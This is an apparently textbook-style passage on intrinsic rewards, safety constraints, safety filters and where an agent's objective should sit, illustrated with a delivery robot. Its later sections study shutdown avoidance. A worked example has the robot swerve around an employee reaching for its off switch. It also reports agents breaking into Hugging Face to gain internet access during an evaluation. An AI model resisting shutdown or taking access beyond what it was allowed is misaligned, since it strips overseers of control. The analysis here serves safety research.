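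The static doesn't affect empowerment, since no action affects the static. A remote control adds one more distinguishable outcome, "the picture changed", which raises empowerment at the junction from 2 bits to $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, however many channels there are. This makes the television only slightly attractive. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a different problem. In the seminar that Hadi describes, Reece Keller, the first author of the 24-objective comparison, said that such an agent settles in the state where it has the most control, while curiosity can keep an agent moving.

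### Agents that choose their own goals

With the curiosity and novelty rewards above, the robot receives reward for surprise wherever it occurs. It never aims for a particular result, so it has no goal in the sense of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that generate their own goals and learn to achieve them. "Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "end".

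They define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The first part is a compact description, such as the coordinates of the kitchen. The second is a function that measures success, such as 1 if the robot is within half a metre of those coordinates and 0 otherwise. The agent then repeats a cycle:

1. It observes its situation and samples a goal, say the kitchen.
2. It acts for a while using its goal-conditioned policy, and stores what happened.
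3. It applies hindsight relabelling to some of the stored experience.
4. It judges the experience with its own success function, which produces the rewards.
5. It trains its policy on those rewards, and may also revise how it describes goals, how it judges them and how it picks the next one.

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) notes that a good rule for picking goals creates a curriculum from easy goals to harder ones. If the robot picks goals it is getting better at, it will also give up on "make the television show a cat", because practice doesn't help.

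Once a curious robot has learned its surroundings, its bonus fades and the policy trained to earn it has little further use. An autotelic robot, by contrast, finishes training with a set of skills that a dispatcher can call on by naming a goal.

Agents vary in how much of this they do for themselves. Simple autotelic agents choose only which goal to try next, while engineers supply the list of possible goals and the tests for success. Colas and colleagues say that many ordinary goal-conditioned systems become autotelic if the program that generates the goals is counted as part of the agent. The label therefore depends on what one counts as part of the agent, as with the robot's battery gauge.

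### Which drives build useful world models

Keller and colleagues asked which drive leads an agent to collect the best experience for training a world model. They put 24 objectives (nine for curiosity, four for novelty and eleven for control) into the same Dreamer agent and combined them with three ways of learning latent states: reconstructing the agent's observations, predicting the encoder's next output, and matching the encoder's current output.

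In each run, an exploration policy trained inside the world model on the intrinsic reward alone, then collected real experience from which the world model learned. A separate policy learned the task inside the world model, using a reward predictor trained on the task rewards the explorer happened to receive. Neither kind of reward trained the world model directly, so an intrinsic reward could improve the model only by leading the explorer to collect better data.

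In the first test, agents could not practice the task. On 25 simulated movement tasks, where the agent sensed its own joints, agents trained with many of the drives did as well as one trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools that the agent plays from images, the best drive reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Control methods did especially badly with images. Keller and colleagues suspect this is because mutual information is hard to estimate from images, but the world model also received no information about which skill the agent was using, which may have put skill discovery at a disadvantage.

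In the next test, the agent could practice the task, learning it with a new policy while keeping its world model and stored experience. The table shows how much selected drives raised the final score above that of an agent starting from scratch, as a percentage of the task-trained score. Each figure is an average over nine combinations of task and model.

| Drive | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
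| Proto-RL (distance to the third-nearest of a set of stored states) | Novelty | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8 |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | 20.1 |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Curiosity | 12.8 |
| APT-style (distance to the 16 nearest states) | Novelty | −1.7 |

Curiosity methods were the strongest family overall, particularly with a model that reconstructs its observations, although a novelty method had the highest average in this comparison. Added complexity often did not help. For example, plain prediction error beat the more elaborate Intrinsic Curiosity Module. One reason plain prediction error did so well may be that none of these environments was designed to test for the noisy-television problem.

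Never Give Up did especially well in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. But the Never Give Up agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so for a single task it used more steps in total than learning the task directly. Exploring first is worthwhile if the agent reuses its model for several tasks, or if practice on the task is much harder to obtain than free exploration.

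In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm driven by random network distillation learned enough to open the microwave every time, but none of the drives tested led to success with the hinged cabinet.

#### When more imagination hurts

Keller and colleagues also varied how long the new policy trained inside the fixed world model before it practised in the real environment. For a simulated walking body, more training in the model improved both its first attempts and its later progress. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first attempts but reduced later progress. With 500,000 updates, the first attempts got no better and later progress became much worse.

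Their explanation is that the model can imagine familiar situations well but represent poorly the steps needed to get further in the game. A policy trained in it for too long commits to what the model already covers, and then explores less when it should be learning something new. The effect resembles model exploitation, except that the harm comes from what the model leaves out, and the model may be accurate about everything the policy does.

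### Comparing drives with animals

We can also judge a drive by whether it reproduces what animals do when nobody rewards them. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) studied larval zebrafish whose heads were held still in front of moving stripes. The fish struggle, give up, and later try again when swimming doesn't change what they see.

Their drive, 3M-Progress, compares two world models. The agent learns one while swimming freely, and that model then stays fixed. The other keeps learning in the new situation. If $\epsilon_t$ is the mismatch between their predictions and $\hat\epsilon_t$ is its recent average, the reward is

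$$r_t = \lvert \hat\epsilon_t - \epsilon_t \rvert.$$

If the average is 2 and struggling raises the mismatch to 5, the reward is 3. As the average climbs towards 5, the reward for struggling disappears, and resting, where the two models agree, becomes the better choice. Resting then lowers the average until struggling is the better choice again. The agent uses the world models only to compute the reward, not to plan.

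The simulated fish alternated between swimming and resting, while agents with four standard drives settled into one or the other. The researchers matched each recorded brain cell with the most similar unit in the agent's network. The match was about as close as a match between two real fish, although the agent had never trained on brain data.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Hadi points out that two underlying patterns account for nearly all the brain activity during this behaviour, which makes that activity easier to match. An agent driven by prediction error explained about 60% of the variation in activity even though it behaved quite unlike a fish. The designers had also trained the fixed model with a reward that made the agent rest once it was back in position, so the difference between effort and rest was partly built in.

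Other animals may have other drives. Another paper titled *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 drives in a simulated fruit fly. Of these, DIAYN gave the best combined match to real flies' turning and to the brain activity that weakly predicts a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

### Adding a bonus to a task reward

Designers often add an intrinsic reward to a task reward to help an agent explore, but the added reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot starts next to the noisy television and gets a bonus of 1 for each step it watches. With $\gamma = 0.9$, watching forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while delivering the parcel by the corridor is worth 6.56, so the best policy is now to watch television. Any lasting bonus above about 0.66 per step has the same effect.

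Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a potential, $\Phi(s)$, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential rises from 0 in room A to 4 just outside room B, and is 0 after the trip ends. The bonuses along the corridor are as follows.

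| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | −4.0 | −2.624 |

The discounted bonuses add up to zero because a penalty at the end cancels the rewards along the way. In general, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot starts, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best. The robot also gains nothing by waiting near something attractive. If the spot in front of the television has a potential of 10, each further step there reduces the robot's reward by 1.

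In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that giving a learner these bonuses produces the same updates as adding the potential to its initial value estimates instead. The bonuses therefore act as a first guess about which states are good and do not change the objective.

Curiosity bonuses are usually not potential-based. The reward for surprise depends on how well the agent's model predicts the outcome at the time, so the same move may earn 6 on the first visit and 1 on the tenth, and the reward is not subtracted again when the agent leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus that is not potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

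Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses by effectively subtracting the agent's accumulated bonus at the last step of each episode. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that this treats information as worthless once the episode ends, even though the agent can still use it in the next one. They instead define the potential over the agent's whole history. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, it must eventually level off, after which the bonus can barely affect which policy is best. The number of rooms visited so far meets these conditions, but the latest prediction error doesn't because it goes up and down.

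A test of the idea used Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With a bonus for its current distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, it learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without any bonus.

A designer can also keep the two rewards separate, as Keller and colleagues did by giving exploration and the task their own policies. Curiosity then affects the task only through the world model. People still had to choose the Craftax achievements and the kitchen tasks before anyone could judge whether a model was useful. A delivery robot that has explored the whole building may predict exactly what happens at the top of the stairs, but its curiosity reward does not penalize falling, and would have been large for the first fall because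 that fall was surprising.

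## Reaching a place and staying safe

The dispatcher wants the delivery robot to get to room B and never to fall. Getting to room B is a reach goal, which the robot has to meet only once, while not falling is a maintenance goal, which it has to meet the whole time.

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, has a symbol for each kind. $\Diamond\,p$ ("eventually $p$") is true if $p$ holds at one or more steps of a sequence, and $\Box\,p$ ("always $p$") is true if $p$ holds at every step. The robot's full assignment is

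$$\Diamond\,(\text{in room B}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,(\text{not fallen}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and".

A record of a single trip can prove that the robot reached room B. One fall proves that it has failed to stay safe, but no record is long enough to prove that it will never fall. The robot can stop working on the reach goal once it has made the delivery, but it has to keep avoiding the stairs even after a year without falling.

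Some maintenance goals are less strict. "Always eventually charged", $\Box\Diamond\,(\text{charged})$, lets the battery run low as long as the robot keeps recharging it. "Not fallen until in room B" no longer applies once the robot reaches room B.

Small risks also add up over repeated trips. Suppose the robot now works in a larger building, where the short route takes 10 steps with a 2% chance of a fall per trip, and the long route takes 16 steps with a 0.1% chance. Either route will probably be safe on any one trip. But a robot that always takes the short route will more likely than not have fallen by its 35th trip, while one that always takes the long route will not reach that point until its 693rd.

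The robot's world model will have been trained on very few falls. Recordings of 300 trips by the long route have a 74% chance of containing none, so a model trained on them could easily predict no risk at all. Engineers would need about 3,000 trips without a fall to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. By contrast, almost every recording includes an arrival. An agent can therefore be good at reaching places and still have learned little about improbable events, which is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A planner adds to the problem by favouring routes whose risk the model underestimates.

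### Penalties and limits

One way to combine the two goals is to assign a penalty to falling. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step, 50 for leaving the parcel undelivered, and $C$ for a fall. The robot chooses the option with the lowest expected total penalty.

| Option | Expected cost | $C = 100$ | $C = 1{,}000$ | $C = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | $10 + 0.02\,C$ | 12 | 30 | 1,010 |
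| Long route | $16 + 0.001\,C$ | 16.1 | 17 | 66 |
| Stay put | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The robot takes the short route if $C$ is below about 316 and the long route if it is between 316 and 34,000. Above 34,000 it never leaves, because even a 0.1% chance of a fall is worse than failing to deliver.

That range is wide, but it depends on the model's predictions. If the model's training data includes no falls on either route and the model assigns both a risk of 0.1%, no value of $C$ makes the robot take the long route. As the penalty rises, the robot switches directly from taking the short route to staying put.

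A designer can instead set a limit, such as a 0.5% chance of a fall per trip. This rules out the short route and leaves the long route as the better of the two remaining options. The designer doesn't have to decide how many steps a fall is worth. Any limit from 0.1% up to just under 2% gives the same result, while a limit of 0.05% keeps the robot at home. Because the limit applies to each trip separately, the risk adds up: a robot with a 0.5% chance of falling on every trip would have a 39% chance of falling at least once in 100 trips.

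A decision process with such a limit is known as a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve one is to let the learning algorithm find the penalty:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big[P_{\text{fall}}(\pi) - d\big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost excluding falls, $d$ is the limit on risk, and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that replaces $C$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's risk exceeds $d$ and lowers it when the risk is below $d$.

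Suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and each update changes it by 2,000 times the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit. The robot begins with the short route, so each update adds 2,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 30. After 11 updates $\lambda$ is 330, and the robot switches to the long route. Each update now subtracts 8, and the robot switches back to the short route after two updates.

If this continues, the robot takes the short route on about 21% of trips, and its average risk is exactly the permitted 0.5%. Mathematically this is the best solution, because the long route alone uses only a fifth of the permitted risk. But the dispatcher probably did not want the robot to run a 2% risk on one trip in five. To prevent that, the limit has to apply to each trip rather than to the average.

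### States from which a fall is unavoidable

Control theorists often ask from which states the robot can still avoid a fall. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe the standard method. A designer first defines a failure set, which contains the states where the failure has already happened. A margin function $\ell(s)$ is negative inside this set and positive outside it. For the delivery robot, the margin could be its distance from the top stair. The safety value is

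$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from now on if it does its best to stay safe. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad moment. Here only the worst moment counts, as "always" requires.

Suppose the robot is rolling straight towards the stairs at 3 metres per step, and braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per step at each step. Once it brakes, it covers 2 more metres, then 1, and then stops. If it starts braking 5 metres from the edge, it stops with 2 metres to spare, so $V = 2$. If it starts 2 metres from the edge, its margin at that point is 2, but $V = -1$ because no action can prevent the fall. This state is outside the failure set but inside the unsafe set, which contains every state with a negative $V$.

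Reach-avoid analysis adds the destination. With a second function $g(s)$ that is zero or more only in room B, the formula becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max\big\{g(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\big\}\Big\}.$$

The reach-avoid value is zero or more only if the robot can get to room B without falling first. A robot with a flat battery in the middle of the corridor passes the safety test, since it will never fall, but it fails the reach-avoid test because it can't get to room B.

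### Safety filters

A safety filter uses the safety value to check actions that another system proposes. Before each action, the world model predicts the next state. If that state's safety value is above a threshold, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action from a separate policy trained only to stay safe. Because the filter doesn't depend on the task, the same one can check actions from a planner, a learned policy or a person with a joystick.

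A margin function is easy to write for the distance to a staircase, but not for spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise failures from latent states and used it as the margin function. They then learned the safety value and the safe policy inside the world model.

They first tried this on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate the exact answer. From 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, the filter that used camera images avoided it 240 times, and a filter that received the car's true position avoided it 246 times. When they removed right turns from the world model's training data, the filter wrongly classified a collision as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it.

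In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The basic policy was a Dreamer agent with a tuned penalty for toppling a block. The researchers compared it with the same policy under two kinds of filter. One estimated the risk of a topple and blocked actions whose risk exceeded a set limit. The other used the safety value. Each row covers 50 attempts.

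| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety-value filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the risk limit mostly stopped the arm from doing its task, much as too large a penalty keeps the delivery robot at home. The arm knocked over a block in 18 attempts with the penalty alone and in ten with the safety-value filter, though the difference could partly be chance. In one recorded sequence, the filter flagged the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier flagged it only at step 28, when they had fallen.

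The team also tested a real arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. One policy had learned from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by the wrong end, with the opening sealed. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, from 11 to 4 out of 15. In three of those four, the arm spilled less than 5% of the sweets. A better policy spilled only one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

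The filter needed examples of failure, however, and its training data included 150 demonstrations in which the arm spilled the sweets. Such spills do little harm, but collecting that many examples of a delivery robot falling down stairs would be impractical.

Rare accidents are a further problem. When the world model predicts several possible outcomes, Nakamura and colleagues average their safety values. If a safe outcome has a value of 1 and a fall has a value of −1, a 0.1% chance of a fall lowers the average only to 0.998. They suggest that a more cautious filter could use the worst of several sampled outcomes, but even 100 samples would include such a fall less than 10% of the time. These filters are therefore better at protecting a robot from likely accidents than from unlikely ones.

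*AnySafe* (2025) makes the maintenance goal an input, as a goal-conditioned policy does with the reach goal. A user shows the robot an image of what it must avoid, and the filter adapts without retraining. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the thing to avoid. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies latent filters to a walking robot, the Unitree G1. The filter runs on a separate computer and corrects the commands sent to the robot's own walking controller.

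### Returning to a set point

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and water close to certain levels, a process called homeostasis. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this into a theory of reward. In its simplest form, the agent has a set point $h^*$, its current distance from it is $D_t = |h^* - h_t|$, and the reward is the reduction in that distance:

$$r_{t+1} = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's set point is a battery level of 80%. Charging from 30% to 50% earns 20 points, but charging from 80% to 90% loses 10. The same action can therefore be good or bad depending on the robot's condition.

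The loss for moving away from the set point is essential. If the robot earned points for recharging but lost none for running down, it could drain its battery from 80% to 30%, recharge it on the next step and collect 45 points, with $\gamma = 0.9$. With the full formula, the same trick gives −50 + 45 = −5. More generally, the discounted sum of the rewards is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{t+1} = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

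The robot cannot change its starting distance $D_0$, so it does best by staying as close to the set point as possible for as long as possible.

Homeostatic rewards work well for conditions from which the agent can recover, but less well for the stairs, because the robot may be unable to recover from a fall. The simple formula also penalizes a drop from 10% charge to zero as much as a drop from 70% to 60%, although only the first leaves the robot stranded. A designer can make the penalty steeper far from the set point, but then has to choose how steep, which is the same problem as choosing $C$.

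### Whose safety?

So far, "safe" has mostly meant that nothing bad happens to the robot, which is different from the robot being safe for the people around it. If an engineer adds "switched off" to the failure set to stop the robot from draining its battery, the filter will also steer the robot away from an employee reaching for the off switch, for the same reason that it steers the robot away from the stairs.

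An agent might also avoid shutdown when no one has told it to. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves and acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of the conference talk, is a chess robot that resists shutdown because a robot that is off plays no chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. For self-preservation, the argument has these steps:

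1. The agent chooses whichever action its model predicts will best serve its final goal.
2. For most final goals, the agent can achieve more if it keeps running.
3. The agent's model predicts the shutdown, and some available action would prevent it.
4. By the agent's own objective, that action costs less than the shutdown.
5. The agent therefore prevents the shutdown.

The argument for gaining resources is the same, with "has more resources" in place of "keeps running".

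Suppose an employee is about to switch off the delivery robot as it sets out on the long route. If the robot is switched off, it receives a penalty of 50 for the undelivered parcel. If it swerves around the employee, the trip takes four extra steps and the total penalty is 20, ignoring the small risk of a fall. The robot therefore swerves, although its objective has no term for staying on. It would not swerve if its model didn't include off switches, or if its objective added a penalty of 40 for avoiding an employee, which would bring the total to 60.

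Most of the debate is about how far this reasoning extends to agents whose goals we do not know.

#### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of step 2. They define an agent's power in a state as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well it could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

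$V^*_R$ is the value under the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other place has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

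The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose the robot can end up permanently in one of three rooms or permanently off, and we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these outcomes in every possible order. Being off is best in 6 of the 24 orders, so in the other 18 the best policy keeps the robot running. Similarly, dying in the video game Pac-Man leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's score.

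The theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. They also weight every arrangement of the rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless, or real agents would treat it much like being off, in which case counting states does not predict what they will do.

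This is a strong objection to the counting argument. It does not affect the calculation for the delivery robot, which would avoid both Dreamland and the off switch because either would stop it from delivering parcels.

#### From useful to likely

Thorstad also separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. The claim that agents will pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity is even stronger and needs its own argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that going from instrumental convergence to dangerous resistance to shutdown requires substantial extra assumptions.

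In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and proves that, for any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. Given only a choice between swerving and letting an employee switch it off, such an agent would swerve half the time. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds that the agent tends to favour actions with more predictable results, often avoids changes to its own desires, and tends to favour actions that could give it more choices later.

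But the option that leaves an agent more choices can also be the one more likely to kill it. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of its possible plans begin with playing.

Gallow and Turner et al. reach different conclusions partly because they allow different goals. Turner et al. attach rewards to states, so being off is worth the same however it came about. Gallow's agent can also have preferences about the actions that led to a state. For example, it might prefer not to swerve around people. Both analyses assume random goals, but engineers train real agents for particular tasks. The argument for self-preservation is therefore most convincing when we know the goal and know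 that the agent has to keep running to achieve it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that survival never reduces an agent's options if the agent could, by doing nothing, still bring about whatever would have happened without it. In this idealised sense, survival is useful for any goal. But the paper also argues that real choices usually open some options and close others, so there may be no general answer about which choice gives an agent more power.

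Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome can avoid it with A, but has a 1/6 chance of getting it with B. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with A and a 1/2 chance with B. So we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict which option it will choose. Tarsney thinks the argument is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because most of them would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome, unless they already expected to do well without it or pursuing it had very serious downsides.

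Some evidence now comes from real systems. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. This is a clear example of acquiring resources for later use. Yet some agents gave up their own working environments to pass information to others, so they did not put their own survival first.

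#### Designed in or derived

Self-preservation can thus be a final goal that designers build in, or it can follow from another goal. The delivery robot may behave the same way in both cases, but respond differently to a software update that switches it off for 5 steps and shortens its route from 16 steps to 8. A robot that stays on only to deliver parcels accepts the update, because the trip now takes 13 steps in total. A robot with "switched off" in its failure set refuses the update, however much time it would save.

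Designed-in self-preservation is easier to remove than derived self-preservation, because an engineer can delete "switched off" from the failure set. Derived self-preservation comes from the planner, the model and the delivery goal together, so the engineer has to change one of these or add a penalty for resisting people.

Derived self-preservation lasts only as long as the goal it serves. If the robot has a single delivery to make, self-preservation ends on arrival, unless the objective rewards repeatedly checking the delivery. If the robot's job is to keep the corridor clear at all times, self-preservation never ends.

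## Whether the objective should be a separate part of the agent

A practical reason to keep the objective separate is that it is easier to change. An engineer can delete "switched off" from the delivery robot's failure set. If the robot had instead learned by trial and error to keep away from the off switch, that preference would lie somewhere among the thousands of numbers in its policy and be much harder to remove. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio disagree about where the objective should go. LeCun wants to fix it permanently inside the agent, while Bengio wants to build a predictor that has no objective and leave the goals to people outside it.

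### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent whose behaviour comes from internal objectives instead of fixed rules or rewards from a trainer. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion in funding, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The full design is still a plan, which LeCun presented as a long-term vision in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026.

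Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel to room B. A module called the configurator first prepares the others for the task, for example by making the perception module attend to doors and stairs. One decision then takes seven steps:

1. The perception module turns the camera picture into a latent state, and the cost module scores that state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as driving past the stairwell.
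3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, going back through steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. A short-term memory stores the states and their costs.

This is model-predictive control, but the actor can search more directly than the cross-entropy method. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost.

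The cost module has two halves. The intrinsic cost measures how bad a state is right now, and the critic estimates how much intrinsic cost is still to come. Each half is a weighted sum of separate terms:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

Designers write the intrinsic terms, $\mathrm{IC}_i$. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, which he compares to pain, fear and hunger. He also suggests a term for curiosity and one that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints.

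The agent learns the critic's terms, $\mathrm{TC}_j$, from its memory. It takes a past state, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded a little after that state, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's estimate. If the critic estimated 3 for a spot near the stairwell and the intrinsic cost soon afterwards was 8, the squared difference is 25. A critic term can also represent a subgoal, such as getting closer to room B.

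The configurator sets the weights, $u_i$ and $v_j$. With all of them at 1, the robot might compare its two routes like this:

| Route | Danger from the stairs (intrinsic) | Battery drain (intrinsic) | Distance left to room B (critic) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Corridor | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The robot takes the corridor.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor anyone outside the agent may alter the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could then collapse or drift towards something bad. He doesn't explain how this would happen, but one way is easy to see. The modules learn by adjusting their internal numbers to reduce some error or cost. If the stairs term learned in the same way, the easiest way to lower the cost would be to make the term zero everywhere instead of driving carefully. The world model and the critic can learn without this danger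 because their predictions can be checked, the world model's against the next observation and the critic's against the real costs stored in memory. Nothing inside the agent could correct the intrinsic cost, because the agent uses it to evaluate everything else.

### The argument that such an agent is controllable

In a 2025 talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. The argument for expecting this from his architecture needs three premises:

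1. The agent chooses its actions only by minimising its cost.
2. The cost cannot change.
3. People can write a cost whose minimisation they would welcome.

If all three are true, and the world model predicts well enough, people will welcome what the agent does. The most detailed reply is Byrnes (2023), *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how future AI will work. He accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first works out what to write in the intrinsic cost.

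#### Acting on habit and on estimates

The first premise is false of the agent LeCun describes, because that agent can also act without planning. Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, which it can use for one task at a time. It therefore trains a policy to copy the planner's choices and later acts on that policy alone, without using the world model or the cost. LeCun calls planning "Mode-2" and this faster behaviour "Mode-1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 2 and System 1.

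Suppose the robot has learned from a hundred planned trips to turn right when it leaves the lift, and a builder has since removed the railing on that side. A planner would predict the danger, but the policy may still turn right while the cost module records how bad the situation has become. In Mode-1, as with any other learned policy, the fixed cost influences behaviour only through past training. A designer could put a safety filter on every quick action, but that would mean running the world model again and losing some of the speed.

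Even in Mode-2, part of the cost that the actor minimises is the critic's estimate. Byrnes points out that the critic has to extrapolate from costs the agent has already encountered to plans unlike anything it has tried. An agent that can invent new technology could consider plans with no precedent. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of one of them, the search is likely to find that plan, just as planners find errors in a world model, and the agent would see it as an ingenious solution.

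An engineer could penalise plans that differ too much from past experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to severely limit the agent's ability to learn new things or do research, the things people would want it for.

#### Fixed terms with adjustable weights

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic terms are fixed, but the configurator can change their weights. If it lowers the weight on the stairs from 1 to 0.25, the short route's total cost is 0.25 × 6 + 1 = 2.5, while the corridor's is still 4, so the robot takes the short route past the stairwell. Any weight below 0.5 has this effect.

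LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including the terms that act as safety guardrails. He suggests that simple weights may be enough for this part of the cost module. But the configurator could still set a safety term's weight to zero, so a designer would have to fix a minimum weight for each one. LeCun also leaves open how the configurator could learn to break a task into subgoals, so it is unclear what it would do in practice.

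If nobody outside the agent may modify the intrinsic cost, its designers also can't correct their own mistakes in an agent that is already running. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests reading "immutable" more loosely, to mean that the cost changes very slowly, when engineers release a new version. That would allow corrections, but the argument for control would then also depend on the agent not interfering with the engineers. Even if the cost is fixed, its inputs are latent states whose meaning can shift as the agent learns.

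#### Writing a cost that people would welcome

Byrnes aims most of his criticism at the third premise. He takes three of the terms LeCun suggests and asks what an intelligent agent would do to keep each one low:

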